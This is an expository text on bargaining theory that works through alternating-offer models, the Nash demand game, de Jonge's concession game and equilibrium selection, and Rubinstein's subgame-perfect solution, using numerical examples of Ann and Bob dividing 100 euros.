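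Other versions of alternating offers change one element and keep the rest. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, set no limit on the number of turns. They therefore have to assign a utility to a negotiation that never ends, and they let a share lose value with every period of delay, since otherwise the parties would have no reason to hurry. They also let a party ask for 70 after asking for 50. If the protocol forbade taking back concessions, *A*(*h*) would contain fewer moves after the request for 50.

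#### What each party observes

In the game so far, both parties see every move. But messages between computers can arrive late, so de Jonge adds another player, called *nature*, to account for the delays. Nature chooses at random, with probabilities that the modeller fixes in advance, and has no utility function.

Suppose that nature decides whether Bob's reply to Ann's opening of 70 reaches her in time, and she hears nothing. Bob may have accepted, or he may have proposed 50 each. Ann can't tell these two histories apart, so she can't plan a different action for each. Her strategy must therefore be a function of the history *she has observed*, which here consists of her own proposal and a silence. Bob knows what he sent, so his observed history differs from hers.

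Delays also change the numbers in the table. If the rules require an acceptance to arrive before the deadline, and one in ten acceptances on the final turn arrives too late, the firm plan earns Ann 63 euros on average if Bob gives in. The yielding plan still earns her 50, as long as messages on earlier turns arrive safely.

Card games pose the same problem, since players see only their own cards. For a simplified three-player poker game, Nash described each strategy by its *behavior parameters*, the probabilities of each action in each situation a player might face. In the equilibrium he calculated, the first player opens with a high card about 31% of the time. A negotiator's strategy could likewise assign probabilities to several moves instead of specifying a single move.

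Letting a strategy depend only on the latest offer would make it far simpler, but Binmore and colleagues object that this would also limit what the other party can believe. If Ann's strategy is to propose an even split regardless of the past, Bob must expect an even split next time even if she has demanded 60 on every turn so far. A real Bob would surely start to doubt this, and only strategies that can depend on the whole history allow for that doubt.

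### Contracts, promises and collusion

Taken literally, the premise about channels is false for most negotiations between people. Ann and Bob can telephone each other the night before. The modeller can add the call to the game as a set of earlier moves, but Ann and Bob might also have met for coffee before the call, and the same problem arises for any earlier contact.

This regress does not harm the argument as long as nothing enforces what the players say, because the argument needs only Harsanyi's condition that the players cannot bind themselves from outside the game. If a notary could hold them to a contract fixing all their moves for the next day, the next day's talks would only carry out that contract, and a model that began with Ann's opening offer would leave out the actual negotiation.

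A signed contract can still be binding under that condition, because the rules of the game determine what happens when an offer is accepted. Serrano quotes Nash's 1953 article on this point: "we need a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". Serrano adds that non-cooperative models always rely on some such enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two suspects each gain by betraying the other, they choose separately, but something outside their control carries out the sentences.

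The modeller can also replace the umpire with further moves. Suppose that after Bob accepts 60–40, the whole 100 euros goes to Ann, who owes him 40. If she refuses to pay, he sues at no cost and wins with probability *q*. If he wins, she has to pay the 40 plus a fine of 20. Paying costs her 40 and refusing costs her 60*q* on average, so she pays if *q* is at least two thirds. Where the courts are reliable, it is simpler to leave out these moves and assume that acceptance is binding.

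Serrano instead concludes from the presence of enforcement in both branches that they differ in how much detail their models contain. Non-cooperative theory uses the extensive and strategic forms, while cooperative theory uses only the payoffs that groups can reach. On this view, any model with negotiation strategies is already non-cooperative, so the premise about channels is unnecessary. The premise does matter on Harsanyi's definition, because a model could spell out every offer and still let the parties bind themselves by means outside it.

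De Jonge remarks that one could still see automated negotiation as part of cooperative game theory. This is reasonable, because negotiating programs exchange messages and make binding agreements. The ice-cream sellers' situation is a cooperative game if we model only their advertising and assume they can sign a contract, but it becomes a non-cooperative game once we treat their offers and signatures as moves. Ranking ways of reaching the contract requires the non-cooperative description, however the field as a whole is classified.

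It is harder to decide whether commitments belong among the moves. Suppose Ann could bind herself to hold out for 70. Binmore and colleagues point out that Bob could then do no better than bind himself to hold out for the remaining 30, and that the same reasoning supports any other division. Following Schelling, they doubt that negotiators can often make such commitments. Bob can ignore Ann's claim that an offer is final unless she would gain by walking away after he refuses. Binmore and colleagues therefore leave commitments out of the moves and require threats to be credible. In Nash's model, by contrast, an umpire holds the players to their threats and demands. Both models are non-cooperative, so the choice between them depends on whether the negotiators in question have anything like an umpire.

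Side promises raise a smaller difficulty. Ann might offer Bob 40 euros and add that she will help him move house. If the contract covers the help, the set of possible proposals should include the combined offer. If it does not, Bob has to judge whether she will have any reason to help when he moves. Nash similarly pointed out in 1951 that a theorist can include payments between players in the game instead of assuming that they happen outside it.

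#### Two negotiators against a third

With two parties, each can consider every change to its own plan, and a joint change would need the consent of both. With three, two of them can change their plans together at the expense of the third. Suppose Carol proposes how to divide 100 euros among Ann, Bob and herself, and the three decide by majority vote. If the vote fails, each gets 10 euros and the rest is lost. If Carol proposes to keep everything, Ann and Bob can both vote no and get 10 euros each instead of nothing.

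If all three vote yes on a proposal that leaves Ann and Bob with nothing, their votes form a Nash equilibrium, because a single no would not change the result. Ann and Bob could each get 10 euros by voting no together. They would only need to talk beforehand. They don't need a contract, because once Bob votes no, Ann does better by voting no as well. The model assumes that everyone chooses alone, and it gives no reason to rule out the equilibrium in which all three vote yes.

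A binding pact between two negotiators can change a third's best strategy. Suppose Carol can propose either 30 for Bob, nothing for Ann and 70 for herself, or 40 each for Ann and Bob and 20 for herself. If Bob votes independently, he accepts the 30, and Carol does much better with the first proposal. But if he and Ann have bound themselves to reject anything that gives either of them less than 40, the first proposal fails and leaves Carol with 10, so the second is better. A modeller who overlooked the pact would recommend the wrong proposal to her.

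The remedy is to model the pact as a move in the game. Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, models cooperation through acts of acceptance. A coalition forms when one player accepts another as its agent. If Bob accepts Ann, for example, she then acts for them both. If Carol can't see this happen, she observes the same history with or without the pact, so her strategy has to allow for both possibilities. The method works only if the modeller knows that such pacts are possible, and the modeller may not, because collusion is usually secret.

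### Advice against a forecast opponent

Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, gave advice to negotiators without solving a game. In *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) he recommended helping one party act as rationally as possible while describing how the other party is likely to behave. Ann would estimate how Bob will respond to each offer and choose the plan with the highest expected utility.

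In the two-by-two table, let *p* be Ann's estimate of the probability that Bob gives in. The firm plan brings her 70*p* on average and the yielding plan brings 50, so the firm plan is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. She doesn't have to know Bob's utility function, assume that he is rational, or find an equilibrium.

The method can also produce an opening demand. Suppose Ann can make one demand, which Bob can only accept or refuse. She believes that he will refuse anything below some minimum, and that every minimum from 0 to 100 euros is equally likely. If she demands *x*, he accepts with probability (100 − *x*)/100, so her expected gain is *x*(100 − *x*)/100. This is highest when she demands 50, which gives her an expected gain of 25. If she had a reservation value of 20, she would maximise (*x* − 20)(100 − *x*)/100 and demand 60. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024), on optimal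 concessions for a negotiator with a reservation value, cites Raiffa's work.

Ann does even better if she can make a second demand after a refusal. Her best plan against this forecast is to ask for 66.67 first and, if Bob refuses, 33.33. Bob accepts the first demand one time in three, and one time in three he refuses it but accepts the second, so she gets 33.33 on average.

The first premise is therefore somewhat stronger than Ann needs. To rank her plans, she needs only the outcome, or average outcome, of each one given how she expects Bob to behave. The model can represent Bob as a set of probabilities, as it would nature, rather than as a player who chooses. But her own offers still have to be moves, so the cooperative model remains inadequate.

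But Bob may be making forecasts too. If he realises that Ann will come down to 33.33, he has no reason to accept 66.67, because he loses nothing by refusing and will double his share. If every Bob reasons like this, Ann's first demand always fails and her second succeeds two times in three. She then gets 22.22 on average, which is less than the 25 she would have got from a single demand of 50. Ann had forecast how Bob would respond if he expected no better offer, but under her plan he could expect one.

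To avoid this mistake, Ann has to forecast Bob's response to her whole strategy, which depends on what he thinks that strategy is. An equilibrium resolves this circularity by requiring each party's plan to be a best reply to the other's actual plan. Equilibrium can describe people poorly, and if Bob really does take the first offer above his minimum, Raiffa's advice is better for Ann than the equilibrium. The case for using an equilibrium is stronger when many people use the same plan. A negotiating program that concedes on a fixed schedule will eventually face opponents whose designers have noticed the schedule, and the behaviour of earlier opponents will then be a misleading guide.

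Raiffa's position gets some support from the other side. Binmore and colleagues write that their theory is unlikely to offer more than "background interest" to people who write manuals on practical bargaining. They aim to predict the agreement that highly rational parties would reach, and they consider how to improve one's bargaining skills a psychological question. The four premises establish that comparing strategies requires moves and outcomes, but not that the best strategy to use is an equilibrium strategy.

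### What no list of moves includes

In the 1953 article, Nash himself conceded the main objection to turning a negotiation into moves, which is that "one cannot represent all possible bargaining devices as moves". He wrote that the theorist has to formalise and restrict the process, but in a way that still lets each participant use "all the essential strength of his position".

The theorist has to judge which strengths are essential before the mathematics starts. Say Ann is good at long silences, and Bob finds them so unpleasant that he raises his offer to end them. She has no such move in the four-turn game, so the game will understate her strength. The theorist could add a move called "wait" that lowers Bob's utility each time she uses it. But her tone of voice, the photograph of her children on the desk, and the order in which she brings up the issues may also affect the outcome. Each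 addition makes the game larger, and no theorist could add everything.

Persuasion is a deeper problem because it can change what the parties want. If Ann convinces Bob that money has never made him happy, his utility function changes during the talks. Cooperative game theory has no advantage here, since Luce and Raiffa, when they defined cooperative two-person games in the 1950s, stipulated that the talks do not change how the players evaluate the outcomes. Researchers on automated negotiation have developed other tools for argument. Kraus's survey, *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, covers logic-based mechanisms for argumentation as well as techniques from game theory and economics.

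Binmore and colleagues accept much of the objection, saying that the very concrete procedures of non-cooperative theory rarely occur in practice and that even a well-judged model of the bargaining process may be too cumbersome to apply. In their view cooperative theory is in a sense "too general" and non-cooperative theory "too special". An applied economist who wants to know how a wage depends on a union's strike fund would rather have a simple formula than a game tree. Cooperative theory supplies such formulas, and non-cooperative models can help economists choose among them. Nash similarly wrote of his negotiation model and his axioms that "each helps to justify and clarify the other".

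The objection is weakest when software conducts the negotiation. If a protocol lets programs send only proposals and acceptances, those are the only moves apart from the timing of the messages, and Ann's silences and photographs have no equivalent. The modeller can copy the rules from the protocol. If the protocol also allows free text, the difficulty returns, because there are too many possible messages to list and their effect depends on how the other side interprets them.

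## Why a negotiation has many equilibria

Most games that model a negotiation protocol have several equilibria, so Ann can't find her best strategy just by solving the game. Each equilibrium gives her a different forecast of what Bob will do, and each forecast is consistent but calls for a different plan. This is true even if Ann and Bob know each other's utility functions exactly, so we will assume that they do.

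### The Nash demand game

The simplest case uses the envelopes again, but each claim can now be any whole number of euros from 0 to 100. As before, claims that add up to more than 100 leave both parties with nothing. Economists call this the *Nash demand game*, after Nash's 1953 article, in which the parties first choose their threats and then name their demands in this way.

If Bob claims 40, Ann's best reply is 60, since a higher claim gets her nothing and a lower one gets her less than 60. If Ann claims 60, Bob's best reply is 40 for the same reason. So 60 and 40 form an equilibrium, and so does every other exact division of the 100 euros, such as 7 and 93, which makes 101 equilibria. (When one party claims everything, the other gets nothing whatever it claims, so it can't gain by changing.) There is also an equilibrium in which both claim 100 and both get nothing. No other pair of claims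 is an equilibrium. If the claims add up to less than 100, either party could gain by asking for more, and if they add up to more than 100, at least one party could get something by lowering its claim to what the other has left.

Randomising adds more equilibria. The randomised equilibrium from the small table still exists when any whole number can be claimed, and there is a similar one for any two unequal claims that add up to 100. In the worst of these, each person claims 1 euro with probability 1/99 and 99 euros otherwise. A claim of 1 always succeeds. A claim of 99 succeeds one time in 99, so it also brings 1 euro on average, and any claim in between brings less. Neither Ann nor Bob can do better by changing strategy alone, and about 98% of the time they both get nothing.

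Knowing the utility functions doesn't narrow down the equilibria much. Making Bob risk-averse moves the Nash bargaining solution in Ann's favour, but the exact divisions that are equilibria of the demand game stay the same, because they depend only on each party preferring more money to less. A reservation value does rule some out. If Bob has the cousin's 30 euros to fall back on, he would rather claim too much and get no deal than settle for 29, so only 71 of the 101 divisions remain equilibria.

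Ann could also try to rule out foolish claims. A claim of 0 never does better than a claim of 1 and usually does worse, so she can assume that Bob won't make it. Her own claim of 100 then can't succeed, so she can rule that out too, and Bob can do the same. No other claims can be ruled out this way, because each claim from 1 to 99 is the best reply to exactly one of the other person's remaining claims. Ann still doesn't know which claim Bob will make.

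Nash dealt with the many equilibria by *smoothing* the game, which means blurring the line between compatible and incompatible demands. Duman and Trockel have also studied this device. Taking turns does not by itself reduce the number of equilibria, although it lets the parties react to each other, as real negotiators can. With sealed envelopes, each party moves once, without seeing what the other does. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, present theories from the 1980s that use a game with successive moves to bring time into bargaining explicitly.

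### Conceding to a target and no further

A theorem in de Jonge's textbook covers negotiations in which the parties react to each other. Suppose two parties take turns making offers from a finite set and have enough time. Then for every offer that is Pareto-optimal and individually rational, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the parties agree on that offer.

The proof constructs an equilibrium for any such offer *ω*. Ann lists the offers that are worth more to her than *ω*, from best to worst, and puts *ω* at the end. She proposes them in that order, one on each of her turns, and repeats *ω* once she reaches it. She accepts a proposal from Bob if it is worth at least as much to her as *ω*, and refuses it otherwise. Bob does the same with a list based on his own utility function.

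Suppose *ω* gives Ann 60 euros and Bob 40, and they negotiate in steps of ten euros. Ann asks for 100, then 90, 80, 70 and 60. Between these demands, Bob offers her 0, 10, 20 and 30. Ann reaches 60 on the ninth turn, and Bob accepts on the tenth. If the rules allowed only eight turns, they would run out of time before either reached the target, which is why the theorem requires enough time. In steps of one euro, 102 turns are enough for every possible target.

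Two things need checking: that the parties really end at *ω*, and that neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

Ann and Bob end at *ω* because they cannot agree on anything earlier. Every offer that Ann makes before *ω* is worth more to her than *ω*. Since *ω* is Pareto-optimal, such an offer is worth less to Bob, so he refuses it. Ann refuses Bob's early offers for the same reason.

If Bob keeps his strategy, Ann cannot do better than *ω* by changing hers. Bob only proposes or accepts offers worth at least as much to him as *ω*. None of those offers can be worth more to Ann than *ω*, because *ω* is Pareto-optimal and such an offer would make her better off without making Bob worse off. If she gets no agreement, she has only her reservation value, which is lower because *ω* is individually rational. In the example, she could refuse to go below 70, but Bob would stop at offering her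 60 and repeat that offer until time ran out. The same reasoning applies to Bob when Ann's strategy is fixed.

The same proof works whichever target we choose. With whole euros, there is an equilibrium for every division that gives Ann between 1 and 99. So if Ann asks a theorist how far her program should concede, the theorist can find an equilibrium that supports "down to 60" or any other amount in that range.

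The slow descent makes the strategies look like real bargaining, but the proof doesn't depend on it. If both parties proposed *ω* from the start and accepted nothing worse, the same argument would hold after a single offer. The theorem could also be extended to wasteful agreements. Suppose that Ann and Bob each propose and accept only 60 for her and 30 for him, with 10 going to nobody. Neither can get anything else from the other, so this agreement is an equilibrium too. Ann would have to refuse 65 for herself and 35 for Bob, which is absurd, but Bob never offers that, so her plan to refuse it doesn't lower her payoff.

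### An empty threat before the deadline

The strategies in de Jonge's proof are more sensible than that, but they have a similar weakness just before the deadline. In the ten-turn negotiation in steps of ten euros, Bob's plan is to refuse anything below 40. If Ann departs from her plan and proposes 90 for herself and 10 for Bob on the ninth turn, Bob has only the last turn left to respond. If he refuses, he gets nothing, because no later deal is possible. If he accepts, he gets 10 euros. His strategy is to refuse, but once he is in that position he would do better to accept.

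So Bob's plan contains an empty threat, and Ann knows it is empty because she knows his utility function. The threat is still part of a Nash equilibrium, because Ann's possible changes are judged with Bob's whole strategy held fixed, including the refusal. Since he would refuse, she would lose 60 euros by asking for 90. Bob never has to carry out the refusal if she asks for 60, so planning it doesn't lower his payoff.

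The same refusal makes sense earlier in the negotiation. If Ann asks for 80 on the fifth turn, Bob can refuse and expect a better proposal on the seventh. His threat to refuse becomes empty only when refusing cannot get him a better deal.

Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium. How many equilibria this removes depends on the timing of the moves. In the Nash demand game it removes none, because each party writes its claim without seeing the other's, so neither later has to decide whether to carry out a threat.

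Software complicates this, because a program written to refuse anything below 40 euros will refuse 10 on the last turn. If Ann can inspect the code, she has to take the refusal seriously. But the designer's choice is then like Ann's visit to the notary, so the model has to include it as an earlier move. If both designers can set a minimum this way, and neither sees the other's code before choosing, they are playing the Nash demand game again.

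### The concession game

The strategies in the proof differ only in their targets, which suggests a much smaller game in which each party chooses only how far it will concede. De Jonge and Zhang proposed such a game in 2020 for negotiations with a finite set of offers, and named it the *concession game*. They meant to use one of its Nash equilibria as the solution to the bargaining problem. But the game generally has more than one, as de Jonge explains in *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces* (2023), and it wasn't clear which to choose.

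Suppose only two agreements are possible, one worth 60 to Ann and 40 to Bob, and the other worth 40 to Ann and 60 to Bob. Both reservation values are 0. Each party either insists on 60 or is willing to accept 40.

| | Bob concedes | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann concedes** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Ann insists** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This table differs from the one for the envelopes in only one cell, where both players settle for less. Two people with envelopes who both claim 40 get 40 each and waste 20 euros, but two negotiators who are both willing to concede reach one of the two agreements, depending on who gives way first. If both are equally likely to give way first, each gets 50 on average.

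The game has two equilibria without randomising. In one, Ann insists and Bob concedes, and in the other the roles are reversed. In a third equilibrium, both randomise. Let *p* be the probability that Bob insists. Ann gets 60(1 − *p*) on average if she insists and 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) if she concedes. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires 10(1 − *p*) = 40*p*, so *p* is 0.2. By symmetry, Ann also insists with probability 0.2. Each of them expects 60 × 0.8 = 48, which is 2 less than the 50 they could average, because one time in 25 both insist and the talks fail.

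The equilibrium with randomising has the advantage that it treats Ann and Bob alike, and neither has to know who is the favoured party. But it gives strange results when the parties' positions change. If Bob again has his cousin's 30 euros to fall back on, a failure costs him less, so Ann has to insist half the time to keep him indifferent between insisting and conceding. Bob's own probability of insisting stays at 0.2, since it depends only on what Ann stands to lose. Ann still expects 48 euros, but Bob now expects 60 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.5 = 45. A better alternative has made him worse off, so this equilibrium would be an odd basis for advising a negotiator.

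Having several equilibria would matter little if Ann's and Bob's interests were completely opposed, as in chess. In such two-player games, Ann can take her strategy from one equilibrium and Bob his from another, and the resulting pair is still an equilibrium with the same value for each of them. In his 1951 article, Nash called a game "solvable" only if its equilibria can be recombined like this. The concession game is not solvable in this sense, because if Ann plays her part of the equilibrium she prefers and Bob plays his part of the one he prefers, both insist and both get nothing.

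Talking beforehand might help, since Ann and Bob could toss a coin to settle who insists, as with the envelopes. Negotiating programs often can't do this, because their protocol may allow only offers and acceptances. People without a coin can sometimes rely on what Schelling called a *focal point*, an outcome that stands out so clearly that each expects the other to expect it. An even split is an obvious focal point when two people divide 100 euros, but Ann and Bob have none, because neither of their possible agreements stands out.

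### Bringing back the axioms

Another way to choose an equilibrium is to keep the non-cooperative model but apply a rule from cooperative theory, such as picking the largest product of gains. This is harder when there are only a few possible offers, because Nash's theorem assumed a convex set of utilities, which lotteries provide. Without lotteries, the agreements worth (60, 40) and (40, 60) tie at a product of 2,400, and no agreement gives the parties equal utility, as the symmetry axiom would require. Mariotti (2005) extended the axiomatic theory to such cases in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, well before the concession game.

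The more basic objection is that the axioms give a self-interested negotiator no reason to follow them. Suppose a seller and a buyer must choose between two contracts. Contract A is worth 5 to the seller and 1 to the buyer, and contract B is worth 2 to the seller and 3 to the buyer. Without an agreement, both get 0. Nash's rule picks B because the product of the two utilities is 6, compared with 5 for A. A seller who cares only about its own utility might reply that A is also an equilibrium and is worth more than twice as much to it. The seller has no obvious interest in the independence axiom, though it may be an excellent principle for a judge.

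De Jonge's 2023 paper looks for a selection rule that a self-interested agent would want. It assumes that the agent plays each side of the game equally often, or with equal probability. An agent in that position doesn't care only about the seller's utility or only about the buyer's. If the agreement is *ω*, its average utility per negotiation is

½*u*₁(*ω*) + ½*u*₂(*ω*),

where *u*₁ is the seller's utility function and *u*₂ is the buyer's. This is half the sum of the two utilities, so the agent does best if everyone settles on the agreement with the largest sum. The other agents play both sides too, so they want the same thing. The conflict over which equilibrium to use disappears, although everybody involved is still selfish.

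The payoffs sum to 6 under contract A and 5 under contract B, so this rule picks A. The table shows what an agent earns in total from two negotiations, one as seller and one as buyer, if everyone uses the same equilibrium. The last row is the equilibrium in which both sides randomise, with the seller insisting on A with probability 1/2 and the buyer insisting on B with probability 3/7.

| Equilibrium | As seller | As buyer | Total |
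|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A (largest sum) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Contract B (largest product) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Randomising | 2.86 | 1.50 | 4.36 |

De Jonge finds it striking that, in most cases, rational and purely self-interested agents should agree to the deal with the largest sum of utilities rather than the largest product. This is surprising because the utilitarian rule is usually associated with people who care about everybody, whereas here the agent pursues only its own interests, whichever side of the negotiation it is on.

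Sticking to contract A is also safe for each agent once the others do so. A buyer who insists on B against a seller who insists on A gets 0 instead of 1. An agent who insists on whichever contract suits its current role would earn 5 as a seller and 0 as a buyer, one less in total than an agent who always sticks to A.

### Objections to the largest sum

That argument depends heavily on everyone using the same rule. Suppose that some programs aim for the largest sum and others for the largest product, and that each program meets its opponent once as seller and once as buyer. When a sum-maximiser sells to a product-maximiser, the seller insists on A, the buyer insists on B, and neither gets anything. When they swap roles, both are willing to concede, and each contract is equally likely. The totals below are for the program named in each row.

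| | Opponent maximises the sum | Opponent maximises the product |
|---|---|---|
| **Program maximises the sum** | 6 | 2 |
| **Program maximises the product** | 3.5 | 5 |

This is another game with two equilibria. All programs prefer the one where everybody maximises the sum, whereas Ann and Bob disagreed about which equilibrium was better. But a designer who enters a population of product-maximisers should still write a product-maximiser. With these numbers, maximising the sum is the better choice only if at least 6 out of 11 opponents do the same.

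*Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) uses a model of evolving populations to study which convention prevails in the demand game. Claims are limited to a finite list, and two populations, one for each side, meet repeatedly. Most players reply to whatever is customary, but some make mistakes, which under the paper's *logit* rule are rarer the more payoff they lose the player. As mistakes become very rare, one convention comes to prevail over the long run. It is the Nash bargaining solution under the ordinary logit rule, and a new solution if players depart from custom only intentionally, in the hope of a better convention. The outcome therefore depends on how people err, and it need not give the largest sum of payoffs. The players also never change sides, whereas de Jonge's argument requires them to.

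Plenty of real negotiators don't change sides either. A landlord with fifty flats negotiates hundreds of leases as a landlord and perhaps none as a tenant. The tenants have no reason to accept contracts that favour landlords in the hope that things will even out. But agents don't have to take each side exactly half the time. An agent that sells in a fraction *r* of its negotiations averages 5*r* + (1 − *r*) from contract A and 2*r* + 3(1 − *r*) from contract B, so it prefers A if *r* is above 0.4. Agents that buy and sell about equally often will therefore agree with one another, but one that sells only 30% of the time would rather that everyone used B. The assumption holds exactly in a tournament that gives every program both sides of each scenario and adds up its scores, but the results of such a tournament are weak evidence about a housing market.

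The rule also depends on the units of utility, as the utilitarian rule does. If we double the buyer's numbers, which leaves the buyer's preferences unchanged, contract A is worth (5, 2) and contract B is worth (2, 6). The sums are now 7 and 8, so the rule switches from A to B, while the product is still higher for B.

De Jonge's assumption partly answers this. Someone who plays both sides adds up only its own utilities, so it doesn't have to compare its happiness with anybody else's. That works well for a trading firm that measures both buying and selling in euros of profit, but less well for Ann and Bob, because Ann would bring her own tastes to Bob's side of the table and his aversion to risk would stay with him. The sum makes sense only if the utility function belongs to the role and the theorist can express both roles' utilities on one scale. This is possible, for example, when a program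 negotiates for different clients and its owner decides how much each client's satisfaction counts.

Even where both conditions hold, the rule sometimes does not single out one equilibrium. The concession game's two agreements, worth (60, 40) and (40, 60), both sum to 100. The same is true of all 101 exact divisions in the original problem, as long as utility equals euros. An agent that plays both sides can be indifferent among these conventions, because each gives it 50 on average, but it still has to know which one its opponent is using.

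Choosing among equilibria by the largest product, the largest sum or any other principle requires an assumption beyond the protocol and the two utility functions, such as Nash's axioms or equal time on each side. This makes the result partly cooperative in spirit, even though the game is called non-cooperative. The non-cooperative part still rules out agreements that one party would do better to refuse, and it provides a strategy that leads to the agreement, which neither the product nor the sum can do alone. But the equilibrium gives Ann no reason to expect Bob to use the same principle as she does, because following any principle that picks an equilibrium is a best reply to an opponent who follows it too.

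## How timing and rules change the agreement

The demand game has so many equilibria partly because neither player can respond to the other's demand and delay has no penalty. A model that includes more of the bargaining procedure can have far fewer equilibria, without any appeal to fairness or convention. To isolate the effect of the procedure, suppose that only the rules change. Ann and Bob still divide 100 euros, each one's utility equals the euros they receive, and both know this.

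### Empty threats and the single offer

A *subgame* is the part of a game that remains after some history, such as everything that could still happen once Ann has asked for 90. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, including subgames that the strategies never lead to. Reinhard Selten introduced this concept, which excludes empty threats such as Bob's plan to refuse 10 euros on the last turn.

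In a game with a last move, we can find these equilibria by *backward induction*. We work out the best last move, then the best move before it given what will follow, and so on back to the start.

The shortest example is the *ultimatum game*, in which Ann makes one offer and Bob accepts or refuses it. Bob does better by accepting any offer of 1 euro or more, but if Ann offers 0, he gets nothing either way. So there are two subgame-perfect equilibria in whole euros: either Bob accepts every offer and Ann asks for 100, or he refuses only an offer of 0 and Ann asks for 99. Nash equilibrium alone would again allow any split.

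If Bob makes the single offer instead, he gets 99 or 100, although the Nash bargaining solution is still 50 each.

Suppose Bob can now answer a refused offer with one of his own, which Ann can only accept or refuse. If neither of them loses anything by waiting, Bob refuses whatever Ann proposes and takes almost everything on the second turn. With three turns, the advantage goes back to Ann. The outcome in this model depends only on who makes the last offer, which is a strange conclusion about a long negotiation.

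It changes once delay has a cost. Suppose a euro on the next turn is worth 0.9 euros to Ann now and 0.8 euros to Bob. These numbers are their *discount factors*, and Ann's is higher because she is more patient. With two turns, Bob can expect all 100 euros on the second, which is worth 80 to him now, so Ann offers him 80 and keeps 20. With three turns, Ann can expect 100 on the third, which is worth 90 to her on the second. Bob would therefore offer her 90 then and keep 10, and since those 10 euros are worth 8 to him on the first turn, Ann opens by offering him 8. (The money is now finely divisible, and a party who is indifferent accepts.)

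| Number of turns | Who has the last turn | Ann's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 100.00 |
| 2 | Bob | 20.00 |
| 3 | Ann | 92.00 |
| 4 | Bob | 34.40 |
| 20 | Bob | 68.75 |
| 21 | Ann | 72.50 |
| 40 | Bob | 71.33 |
| 41 | Ann | 71.47 |

The last turn matters less and less as the negotiation gets longer, and Ann's share settles at about 71.43.

Binmore and colleagues credit Ingolf Ståhl with the first study of this procedure, published from 1967 onwards. Ståhl used backward induction, which needs a period to start from. For negotiations without a deadline, he assumed that the parties' attitudes to time change, so that at some critical period one of them would rather give in than continue, whatever might happen afterwards. The induction starts from that period.

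### Offers without a deadline

Rubinstein's contribution was to remove the last period. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players make alternating offers on how to divide a pie, with no limit on the number of turns.

The assumptions concern the players' preferences about money and time. Each player prefers more money to less and sooner to later, and prefers any positive share, however late, to endless disagreement. Small changes in a deal have small effects on how much a player likes it. A player's choice between one share now and a larger one next turn must be the same on the first turn as on the fiftieth. A further condition, such as players needing more compensation for waiting when the share is larger, ensures that there is a single solution. Fixed discount factors meet all of these conditions. For example, if each turn of delay reduces a share's value by a tenth,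 a one-turn wait loses a player 6 euros on a share of 60 but only 3 on a share of 30.

Because the players' attitudes don't change over time and there is no deadline, Ann faces the same situation every time it is her turn to propose. So let *a* be Ann's share when she proposes and *b* her share when Bob proposes. A proposer should offer just enough to make the other party indifferent between accepting and refusing. Writing δ_A and δ_B for the two discount factors, this gives two equations:

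*b* = δ_A × *a*

100 − *a* = δ_B × (100 − *b*)

In the first, Ann is indifferent between taking *b* now and getting *a* a turn later. In the second, Bob is indifferent in the same way about his own shares. Substituting one into the other gives

*a* = 100(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B) = 100 × 0.2 / 0.28 = 71.43,

and *b* = 0.9 × 71.43 = 64.29. So Ann gets 71.4 euros if she proposes first and 64.3 if Bob does.

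Ann always asks for 71.43 and accepts 64.29 or more. Bob always offers her 64.29 and accepts 28.57 or more for himself. If Bob refuses 28.57, he can get 35.71 on the next turn, which is worth 0.8 × 35.71 = 28.57 to him now, so he gains nothing by waiting. He would lose by refusing a better offer, but his threat to refuse less than 28.57 is credible because waiting is worth more to him than accepting.

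In equilibrium, Bob accepts Ann's first offer, so nobody waits. Their patience still determines the terms, because it determines what each could get by refusing. If Bob became as patient as Ann, with a discount factor of 0.9, her share would fall from 71.43 to 52.63. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) gives the general formula for a common discount factor δ, under which the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the total and the other party gets δ/(1 + δ). The difference is the advantage of proposing first, and it shrinks towards zero as the time between offers does.

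Ann's patience thus explains the bargaining power that the cooperative model takes as given. A discount factor can also represent the risk that talks collapse. If there is a 10% chance of collapse after every refusal, a party who does not mind delay will still behave as if its discount factor were 0.9.

### Why no other division survives

The two equations show that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Rubinstein proved that it is the only one, even when strategies can depend on the past in complicated ways, such as Ann raising her demands every time Bob refuses. Binmore and colleagues present a shorter proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which bounds what each party could get in any equilibrium.

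Let *m* be the least that Ann gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when she proposes first, and let *M* be the most that Bob gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when he proposes first. (Strictly speaking, these are limits that the payoffs approach and might not reach.)

1. Suppose Ann proposes. If Bob refuses, he becomes the proposer and gets at most *M*, which is worth 0.8*M* to him now. He must therefore accept anything above 0.8*M*, so Ann can secure any amount below 100 − 0.8*M*. Hence *m* ≥ 100 − 0.8*M*.
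2. Suppose Bob proposes. Ann can refuse and get at least *m* on the next turn, which is worth 0.9*m* to her now, so no equilibrium gives her less than that. What the two of them get can't add up to more than 100, and delay only lowers the total. Hence *M* ≤ 100 − 0.9*m*.
3. Putting the second inequality into the first gives *m* ≥ 100 − 0.8(100 − 0.9*m*) = 20 + 0.72*m*, so *m* ≥ 71.43. Ann gets exactly 71.43 in the equilibrium we already have, so *m* cannot be higher either.
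4. The same argument with the inequalities reversed, applied to the most that Ann can get and the least that Bob can get, shows that Ann never gets more than 71.43.

Every subgame-perfect equilibrium thus gives Ann 71.43 when she proposes first. Her first offer is accepted in each one, because after a refusal she would get 64.29 a turn later, which is worth only 57.86 to her now.

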